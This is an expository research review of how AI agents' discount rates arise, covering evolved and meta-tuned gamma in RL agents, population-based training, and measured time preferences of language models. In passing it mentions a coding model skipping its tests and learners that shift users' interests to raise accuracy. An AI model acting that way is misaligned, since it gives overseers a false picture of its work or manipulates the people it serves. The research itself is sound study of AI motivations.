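The discount rate a model learns within episodes does not determine how it values anything after an episode ends. Suppose training episodes last 100 steps, with a 1 percent risk of interruption at each step, and a model learns to discount rewards by 1 percent per step of delay. At least three discount functions fit everything it did in training.

| Delay from the start of the episode | Same rate continues | Nothing counts after step 100 | No discounting after step 100 |
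|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 200 steps | 0.13 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.37 |

The last column could describe a model that discounts only for the risk of interruption and believes that this risk ends with the episode. Rewards inside the episode can't favour one column over another. What the model learns will depend on its starting point and on which rule is easiest for the network to represent. Carlsmith finds it unclear whether a five-minute limit is meaningfully simpler than a one-month limit, so simplicity is not much of a guide.

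Biological theory doesn't fill this gap either. Lu and Wang's formula includes the growth rate of fertility, which is the yearly change divided by the current level. If fertility fell in a straight line to zero at age 50, this term would add 20 percentage points to the discount rate at 45 and 100 points at 49. At 50 the formula would divide by zero, so it gives no discount rate from that age on. A woman of 60 still has some patience. It either comes from care for others, which the formula can't include once fertility is zero, or is a by-product of how she valued the future when she was younger.

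Large rewards can distinguish a smooth discount curve from a deadline. At the start of an episode, a tester could offer the model 10 points at step 100 or 1,000 points at step 200, after making sure it believes that the later reward will arrive and count. A model with a smooth curve, whose discount rate stays the same after step 100, would wait, and so would one that stops discounting at step 100. A model with a deadline would take the 10 points. If the 1,000 points came at step 1,000 instead, only the model that stops discounting would wait. The model with the smooth curve would need an offer of about 85,000 points to wait that long, and the model with a deadline would not wait for any amount.

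The tester would also have to find out what defines the deadline. If every training episode ended at step 100, the model may have learned to give no weight to anything after 100 steps, after the current task, or after the conversation closes. These limits coincide in training but can fall at different times after release, when a single task may run for thousands of steps. Training on episodes of many different lengths would make a fixed step count a poor rule, but it would still not determine whether the model gives weight to what happens after the task is done.

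## What happened when artificial agents' discount factors were evolved or tuned?

The predictions so far come mostly from equations. A few experiments come closer to testing them directly, because an outer process set how much weight an artificial agent gave to later rewards. In some, the process was selection among competing copies of the agent. In others, a second learning algorithm adjusted gamma, the training discount factor, while the agent learned to act. Most of these experiments predate 2025 and used small agents that played games.

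### Selection for high scores

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, let gamma evolve in two versions of Tetris and three Atari games. They ran 12 agents in parallel, all starting with a gamma of about 0.99, and added up each agent's score after every 100 games. The best agent continued unchanged. They filled the other 11 places with copies of agents chosen with a probability proportional to their scores. The copies kept everything the originals had learned, but their settings sometimes changed slightly at random.

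| Game | Course of gamma | Final gamma | Steps until a reward's weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris with only S and Z pieces | Stable | 0.9908 | 75 |
| Tetris on a small board | Fell to about 0.98, then rose | 0.9886 | 60 |
| Amidar | Stable | 0.9880 | 57 |
| Alien | Fell, then rose | 0.9953 | 147 |
| Assault | Rose throughout | 0.9973 | 256 |

Selection depended on the total undiscounted score. The agents also learned from losing, because they received no further reward after a loss. Their learned values therefore already included the risk of losing, so a lower gamma wasn't needed to account for it. Neither the selection criterion nor this risk explains why gamma stayed below 1.

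Chance may explain part of the pattern. Each random change had a standard deviation of 5 percent of gamma's distance from 1, and a line of descent could accumulate about 200 changes in 2,000 rounds of selection. Even if gamma had no effect on the score, these changes would typically have roughly doubled or halved the distance. The distance shrank by a factor of 3.7 in Assault and 2.1 in Alien, and in the other three games it ended within a fifth of its starting value. Only the change in Assault was much larger than chance would typically produce, and it could still be luck, because the published figures are averages over the 12 agents in a population, which share ancestors, and not over repeated evolutions.

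The evolving agents scored much higher than agents with fixed settings, reaching 9,000 points in small-board Tetris compared with 4,900. But their learning rate and amount of random exploration also evolved, so the improvement can't be attributed to gamma alone. The same is true of a test with bad starting values. In Tetris with S and Z pieces, agents with a fixed gamma of 0.8 scored only 3 points under the worst exploration setting, while agents that started with the same settings but could evolve all of them scored 270.

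### Robots that had to survive

Doya's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) used survival and reproduction, a more biological criterion than a game score, to evolve agents in Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that recharge from battery packs and exchange "genes" by infrared. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007), several virtual agents took turns controlling each robot. An agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent in another robot, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy level at the time. The genes set its reward signals, how it switched between behaviours and how it learned.

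The project considered the discount factor, gamma, among other learning settings, but its main findings concern the others. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) reports that random exploration quickly evolved to zero. It also reports that agents that mated more often had a lower trace decay, the setting that controls how far back the algorithm spreads credit for a reward. An earlier paper, *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm* (Eriksson, Capi and Doya, 2003), found that the best learning settings for foraging depended strongly on each other. According to Elfwing's thesis, the settings evolved in that experiment were the learning rate and the amount of exploration. These findings don't show which discount rate survival favours.

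Doya and Taniguchi, in *Toward Evolutionary and Developmental Intelligence*, describe robot colonies in which two types persisted side by side. "Foragers" mated only when fully charged, while "trackers" mated often even when their batteries were low. Foragers were not necessarily more patient, because the genes that distinguished the two types also controlled rewards and the choice between behaviours. A robot could put off mating because a low battery gave it a negative reward, without giving more weight to later rewards.

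Some of the reward signals were "shaping rewards", which an agent receives for progress towards its goal, such as getting closer to a battery. If these signals are accurate enough, an agent that considers only the next step can choose as well as one that plans the whole route. Evolution could therefore produce far-sighted behaviour through good intermediate rewards, and an agent's gamma would then be a poor guide to how well it provides for the future.

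The group also let the discount factor differ between situations. OIST's *ncu FY2012 Annual Report 14* compares simulated agents that had one constant discount factor with agents whose factor depended on their location, and maps the average result of 50 evolutions. An agent of the second kind may discount steeply in one place and gently in another.

### Why a short horizon can improve learning

An agent may do better with a gamma below 1 even if its task doesn't reward speed, because estimates of distant rewards can add more error than information. Suppose a careful plan scores 2 points less than a careless one at the first step, 1 point more at each of the next four, and the same after that, so it is better by 2 points overall. The agent estimates the difference at each step from past experience, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. It adds up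 its estimates over a certain number of steps and picks the plan that seems better.

| Steps considered | True difference over those steps | Chance of picking the careful plan | Chance with 25 times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 99% |
| 100 | 2 | 58% | 84% |

An agent that looks one step ahead counts the drawbacks of the careful plan but none of its benefits. Looking five steps ahead covers everything that matters, and each further step adds only error. With 25 times as much data, the errors are a fifth as large, so looking too far ahead does less harm. A discount factor (gamma) below 1 works like a gradual cut-off because it reduces the weight of later estimates without removing them.

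Jiang and colleagues reported in 2015 that a shorter planning horizon helps when data are scarce. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed that, for several algorithms that learn values by comparing successive predictions, lowering gamma is equivalent to adding an explicit regularizer to the quantity the algorithm minimises. A regularizer is a penalty that keeps a learner from fitting accidents in its data. In their experiments, how well a lower gamma worked depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution and how quickly the environment moved between states.

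Results from Atari games fit this explanation. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 57 games with four fixed values of gamma. On a scale where random play scores zero and a human player scores 100 percent, the median score was 144 percent at a gamma of 0.99, 212 percent at 0.995, 209 percent at 0.998 and 115 percent at 0.999. The two middle values did best, although a player who wants a high score has no reason to discount points at all.

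Xu and colleagues also note that discounting often helps most early in learning, and that raising gamma later can work better than starting with a high value. This could explain why gamma fell and then rose as the agents gained experience in Alien and in small-board Tetris. But gamma could drift far by chance, so two games are weak evidence for this explanation.

This explanation doesn't involve growth or mortality. An agent that discounts for this reason should become more patient when it gets more data, even if its environment stays just as dangerous. Animals also have to learn from limited experience, so part of their impatience could have the same cause, but the experiments on artificial agents can't show that it does.

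### Noisy foresight

The economists Gabaix and Laibson similarly explain human impatience as the result of noisy foresight. Someone who cares equally about all dates may still judge distant rewards less accurately than near ones, and should then give forecasts of distant rewards less weight.

A simple model shows how this produces a discount function. Suppose a person expects rewards to vary around an average of zero with variance s², and a forecast has an error with variance n². The standard statistical rule for combining the two multiplies the forecast by s²/(s² + n²). If the error variance grows in proportion to the delay, so that n² = vt, then the multiplier is

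s²/(s² + vt) = 1/(1 + kt), with k = v/s²

This is the hyperbolic discount function again, even though the person has no time preference and there is no risk of losing the reward. If k is 0.1 per step, the person's estimates of the value of a 15-point reward ten steps away average 7.5 points, so the person would usually take 10 points now instead.

Sozou's agent, which was unsure of the hazard rate, had the same discount function but kept to its plans, whereas an agent with noisy foresight changes its mind. When the 10 points are 30 steps away and the 15 points are 40 steps away, it usually prefers the 15. After 30 steps, it judges the 10 accurately but still undervalues the 15, so it usually takes the 10. Yet it has no reason to commit in advance, because it can expect its later estimates to be more accurate.

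In this account, discounting disappears as forecasts improve. But a reinforcement learning agent with a fixed gamma keeps discounting after it has learned to predict accurately, unless its developers or an outer process raise gamma.

### Tuning gamma by gradient

Xu and colleagues built an outer process that tunes the discount factor, gamma, as the agent learns. Their algorithm updates the agent using one batch of experience and measures the updated agent's performance on another. It then calculates how a slightly different gamma in the update would have changed that performance, and adjusts gamma accordingly. This raised the median Atari score to 268 percent, from 212 percent with the best fixed gamma.

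They also tested the method on a chain of ten states, where the only task was to predict future reward. Half of the steps gave a steady reward of 0.1, and the other half gave random rewards that averaged zero. When each state could have its own gamma, the algorithm learned high values for the steady states and low values for the noisy ones, as one would expect if discounting protects against error. In early tests on Atari, however, giving states separate gammas brought no significant benefit.

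The outer process still depends on a horizon that the developers choose, because measuring the updated agent's performance requires a second discount factor. With this second factor at 0.99 instead of 0.995, the median score was 233 percent. Xu and colleagues mention that this second factor could even give a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps covering many episodes. The outer process could then adjust the agent in response to rewards that come after its current episode has ended.

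Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found a flaw in methods of this kind. The outer measurement used estimates of future reward that the agent had learned with its own, lower gamma. Suppose an agent with a gamma of 0.95 can have 1 point now or 1.5 points in 20 steps. Waiting should score higher on a far-sighted measurement. But the agent's estimates discount the later reward to little more than half a point, so taking the 1 point scores higher and gamma falls.

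One test used a simple environment that requires a long horizon, with the discount factor, gamma, starting at 0.95. When the outer process that tuned gamma relied on short-sighted estimates of success, gamma failed to rise and the agents settled on a short-sighted policy. When the outer process had its own far-sighted estimates, gamma rose and the agents solved the task. In a second test, the game Snake, gamma started at 0.8 and rose with both kinds of estimates, but faster with the far-sighted ones. An outer process that measures success in a short-sighted way can therefore leave agents short-sighted even in a task that rewards patience.

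### Selection for later gain in agents that ignore the future

An outer process can affect how patiently agents behave without changing gamma. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, kept gamma at zero, so the learning algorithm gave no weight to later rewards. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against their past selves, in which each reward depended on the current action and the previous one.

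| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. An agent trained to ignore the future should still defect, because defecting always earns more at the current step. Agents trained by policy gradients alone almost always defected.

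The researchers then added population-based training, regularly replacing the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. They ranked agents by their reward at the last step before each replacement. Agents in large populations now often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent.

The reward table explains why. Each agent's policy was a single number c, its probability of cooperating, and it earned (c − 1)/2 per step on average, so agents that cooperated more tended to rank higher. The policy gradient still pushed every agent towards defecting, because it gave an action no credit for the point that arrived one step later. Short intervals gave selection more chances to counteract this push, and large populations were more likely to include some unusually cooperative agents.

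Cooperation persisted even when selection took place after every step. Selection then had no longer a horizon than the learning algorithm, so a longer horizon cannot explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5, and selection copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original now earns −0.5. By the reward table, both will earn −0.5 one step later, and selection will begin to replace them with cooperators. Defecting brings a gain only once in each place in the population, whereas an agent that is cooperating now has probably just benefited from cooperating before.

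Two further experiments separated the causes. In one, the outer process was a policy-gradient algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the cause is a longer view. The other, which Carlsmith cites, used Q-learning with gamma at zero and no outer process. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent came to cooperate most of the time. Agents always learned to defect unless they started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first step that followed cooperation.

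Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy they call context swapping. They moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without selection, though with ten agents and selection at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service whose learners predicted which articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers selected among 20 learners for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Their interests also changed in runs without selection, and selection increased this change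 only for learners that were right more than 60 percent of the time.

Population-based training can also make agents favor quick rewards if developers compare them before a long task has produced its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrived after one step, soon enough to affect the comparison. Whether training favors quick or delayed rewards depends on which rewards arrive before the agents are compared. An agent with a gamma of zero may still act as if future rewards mattered.

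### Predictions that still need a test

Krueger and colleagues' results support one prediction from biology, that selection over a longer period can favour behaviour whose benefits come later. The evidence on other predictions is less direct. Fedus and colleagues and the researchers who trained foraging agents chose the discounting in advance. None of these experiments varied death rates or population growth to see whether gamma would change, or tested whether a danger shared by all ages cancels out.

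Such tests would be possible in settings from newer work. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection among copies of an AI agent, such as the deployed instances of one model family. All copies face the same situation in each generation, and selection favours behaviour that maximises long-run growth. Robson and Samuelson's results about shared risk should apply under these conditions, but the agent in the model chooses between two objectives, not between an early and a late reward. Developers set gamma by hand in the language-model experiments described earlier, such as the number-guessing game.

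*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates a world closer to the biological models. Agents search for food, reproduce without a partner when they have enough energy, and become more likely to die as they age or starve. The population can grow and shrink. Each agent inherits a reward function with random changes and learns from it during its life. The reward for food evolved to be positive, as expected. The reward for movement evolved to be slightly negative in some cases and strongly positive in others, even though rewarding movement can waste energy.

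The reward function evolved in this world, but researchers could hold it fixed and let gamma evolve instead. They could then raise the death rate equally at all ages. If food is plentiful enough for the population to grow freely, and meals turn into births at a constant rate, gamma should stay the same. If a shortage of food keeps the population constant by reducing births, gamma should fall. Each agent learns during a single life, so it can't learn from its own death the way the Tetris agents learned from lost games, and it would have to inherit any allowance for mortality.

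A higher death rate would also leave agents less time to learn, and scarce data alone can favour a low gamma. The researchers could separate the two effects by letting newborns inherit what their parents had learned, as the copies did in the Tetris experiment.

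## What time preferences do language models show?

Researchers estimate a language model's time preferences from its choices, usually between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. The result is a revealed discount rate. They have to infer it because a language model's goals contain no setting like a Tetris-playing agent's gamma, which researchers can read and change.

### Fitting a curve to choices about money

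In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and a sum between 500 and 30,000 dollars after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of waiting for each amount. Where this probability is one half, the later sum is worth as much to the model as 1,000 dollars now. Dividing 1,000 by that sum gives the weight at that delay, and the weights at all delays form the discount function.

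Suppose a model values 1,000 dollars now as much as 1,200 dollars in one year or 2,000 dollars in five years. Its discount factors are then 0.83 at one year and 0.50 at five years, and a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per year fits both. An exponential curve with the same one-year factor falls to 0.40 at five years, so a model that followed it would value 1,000 dollars now as much as 2,488 dollars in five years.

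A hyperbolic curve fit the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fit them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the others.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the shape of the curve alone doesn't establish this, because the weight also depends on k. The hyperbola in the example gives a reward in five years a weight of 0.50, while exponential discounting at 5 percent a year gives it 0.78. The hyperbola gives greater weight only to rewards more than about 47 years away.

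### Implied interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger amount later. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of them, and looked for the interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A perfectly consistent model would take the money now whenever the later amount was below some threshold and wait whenever it was above. The reliability score measures how close a model came to this, with 1 being perfectly consistent.

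The implied rates ranged from 3.8 percent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested on this applied it correctly at least 94 percent of the time. Varying the user's name among 36 options barely changed the rates.

The rates also varied with the delay, as these four models show:

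| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 discounts almost exponentially, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discount rate falls as the delay grows, as in hyperbolic discounting. But 12 of the 16 models showed the opposite pattern, with a higher average rate over five years than over one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's implied rate was 5.7 percent in the first year and about 9.8 percent a year after that.

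In Fish and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's discount rate hardly changes beyond six months, although its answers to Mazeika and colleagues followed a hyperbola. The wording may matter, because Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, while Fish and colleagues asked it to choose for someone else.

Most models had their highest discount rate at one month, which Fish and colleagues suggest could reflect the trouble of handling a delayed payment. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose 100 dollars now over 105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that five dollars wouldn't make up for having to keep track of it. A fixed cost of 1.34 dollars for any delay, plus interest at 9 percent, would give rates of about 25, 12, 10 and 9 percent at the four delays. These are close to the model's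 actual rates except at one year, so much of the apparent hyperbolic discounting could come from a fixed cost added to exponential discounting.

### Answers that don't form a curve

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. Each model had to name the first question at which it would wait for the later payment.

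Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, waited much more when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. The other ten models responded far less, and some, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction. The two reasoning models also waited more in the role of a finance minister and less in an imagined disaster. They therefore followed instructions about time better than the others, but this doesn't show that reasoning makes models more patient in general.

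The list is also too coarse to measure low discount rates. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 earns a return of 5.3 percent, so anyone who discounts at less than about 89 percent a year should switch at the second question. In one run, a DeepSeek model switched only at the seventh question, which implies a rate of about 500 percent a year or more, but it switched at the fifth when asked again. A person might likewise refuse to wait three weeks for a few cents without discounting larger sums so steeply.

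In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families with sums of up to $85. They estimated how the probability of waiting depended on the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later payment was larger. An agent that discounts should require a larger premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-8B showed this pattern most clearly, but most of the models did not show it. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it required a smaller premium for a longer delay.

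This test is also better at measuring steep discounters than patient ones. An agent that discounts at 5 percent a year needs only about 2.5 percent extra to wait 180 days, and nearly all the offers paid more than that. It would almost always wait, so a few careless answers could determine the slope of the fitted curve.

### Inside a small model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied the choices and internal workings of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, they found that language models had values of k 3 to 8 times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. If these values are per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, people would value 100 dollars now as much as 334 dollars in 180 days, while the models would value it as much as 129 to 178 dollars.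 A model with the 5 percent annual rate typical of *EconEvals* would value it as much as about 102.50 dollars. Models can be more patient than people and still have very different discount rates on different tests.

Writing out its reasoning made a model with 4 billion weights more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a stated deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller payment would arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later payment to $500,000 made almost no difference. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the earlier payment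 at least 95 percent of the time.

The researchers used several methods to find where the small model processes time, including activation patching, which means copying part of the network's internal activity from one prompt to another and checking whether the choice changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. Adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 made the model's odds of giving the long-term answer about 3.4 times higher.

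These layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so they are not devoted to time. The experiments show that a researcher can find and alter activity that affects these choices, but not whether that activity came from human text or from rewards in training, because either could have produced it.

### From stated choices to long tasks

A model that chooses between money now and money next year doesn't go through the year of waiting. In a long task, however, waiting means taking more steps, which may use up a budget or create new incentives to stop.

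*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could take one point at any of 20 simulated minutes or wait until the end for two. It waited until the end in 76 percent of 19,200 runs. About half of the runs that ended early did so at the first decision.

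The results depended heavily on the character the model was told to play. Playing a child instead of an adult made the odds of eating the marshmallow in any minute 66 times higher. When its instructions mentioned neither age nor a craving for sweets, the model almost always waited. Requiring it to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 percent. Each minute was only a message that time had passed, so the model gave up no other rewards by waiting. The test therefore shows more about how the model plays a role than about its patience when steps are scarce.

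Questionnaires can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to 15 standard tests of concern for others, equality and the environment with their choices in multi-round games, such as sharing a limited resource. The answers did not consistently predict choices in the games, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another. This evidence is indirect, because none of the tests measured time preference. But the monkeys described earlier showed a similar gap between standard choices and foraging, and Fish and colleagues leave open whether their implied interest rates carry over to other settings.

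Abels and colleagues also distinguish discounting from limited planning. An agent that discounts predicts later rounds but gives them less weight. An agent with limited planning plans only one step ahead on some decisions and further ahead on others, which no single discount factor can reproduce. A coding model that skips its tests may give little weight to bugs that appear next week, or it may have failed to predict them. Pointing out the likely bugs should change its behaviour only in the second case.

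Abels and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that estimates discounting from a simulated job search. A job seeker who turns down a mediocre offer gives up pay now for the chance of better pay later. The search resembles a long task more than a single question does, because the agent has to keep deciding whether to wait.

### Where the preferences could come from

A model may be impatient because it imitates the people who wrote its pretraining text. This would explain why the child in the marshmallow test ate so much sooner than the adult. When asked about its answer, the DeepSeek model replied that it had simulated a likely human response, although such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values in general become more alike as the models get larger, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data is the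 reason.

Imitation alone fits the *EconEvals* results less well. All 16 models had discount rates far below the average of about 33 percent a year found in experiments on people. The models may instead have learned economics from the same text. Rates of 4 to 7 percent are close to ordinary returns on savings and investments, and GPT-5's rate was nearly constant, as it would be for someone following a textbook on compound interest.

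Instructions to serve a user could also shape the answers. A model that doesn't know a user's finances may recommend taking cash now in case the user has an emergency. That recommendation reflects a judgement about the user's needs and is weak evidence of how much the model values the future when pursuing its own goals. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions about the user's money, a company's money and points awarded to the model.

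Selection by reward is the explanation closest to the biological one, but it seems unlikely to act directly on choices between payments months apart, because few training tasks have rewards that depend on such choices. Reinforcement learning could still affect these choices indirectly, by improving a model's arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions. This might be why newer models answer more consistently.

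Hyperbolic answers are weak evidence that a model faced uncertain hazards in training. An unknown risk of interruption can produce hyperbolic discounting, but so can imitating people who discount hyperbolically. If people do so because of risks their ancestors faced, the model would have learned the pattern from them and not from hazards in its own training. A model that uses simple instead of compound interest would also give perfectly hyperbolic answers, because the present value of one dollar received after time t at a simple interest rate k is 1/(1 + kt).

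The timescales don't match either, since interruptions in training happen over steps or minutes and the questions concern months and years. A model growing more patient the longer an episode has lasted would be a better sign of hidden hazards, but separate questions about money can't reveal this.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

To find out whether rewards shape time preferences, researchers could test one model before and after reinforcement learning. They would start with a pretrained, instruction-tuned model and measure its choices about money, points and long tasks. They would then train eight copies on the same kinds of task, one for each combination of three conditions that can be present or absent: a risk of termination, a budget of steps shared between tasks, and payoffs that grow with waiting.

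If a preference comes from human text or instruction tuning, the starting model should already have it, and the eight copies should stay similar. If all eight change in the same way, the cause is something their training has in common, such as better arithmetic. Only differences between the copies would show that risk, budgets or delayed payoffs had an effect.

The tests should include choices unlike the training tasks, because a narrow habit and a general time preference would look the same in familiar ones:

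| Condition in training | Effect on similar tasks | Further effect if the preference is general |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of termination | Takes early points | Takes money sooner even when later payment is certain |
| Shared budget of steps | Chooses short work | Takes money sooner even when both options need the same work |
| Payoffs that grow with waiting | Waits for more points | Waits for later money even when the gain is small |

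Two more copies could test the hazard explanation of hyperbolic discounting. Both would face the same average risk per step. One would face the same risk in every episode, and the other a hidden risk that varies between episodes but stays fixed within each. Only the second should learn to discount later steps at a falling rate. If both gave equally hyperbolic answers about money, something other than hazard would probably be the cause.

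Researchers would need to train each version several times, because two copies trained the same way could end up with different habits by chance.

Researchers could also test the model before instruction tuning to separate imitation from learned economics. They could have it continue a story about someone short of cash and, separately, a solution to a finance exercise. A model that imitates people should discount more steeply in the story, while one that applies a single learned interest rate should discount at a similar rate in both. A more expensive test would be to pretrain small models with and without texts on finance.

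Some existing comparisons cover parts of this design. Tak and colleagues tested the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo3-7B, which had different training after pretraining. But Qwen3-8B showed the clearest discounting, so comparing the Olmo versions provides little evidence about what changes a discount rate. The researchers also switched Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on and off, which changed the premiums it required for waiting. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the reasoning, not further training.

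Comparing successive releases is less informative, because developers change the data, model size and training all at once. In *EconEvals*, the implied rate fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The number-guessing experiment described earlier came closer to isolating one cause, because it varied gamma and kept the task the same. However, it did not test whether a lower gamma made the model less patient about anything else.
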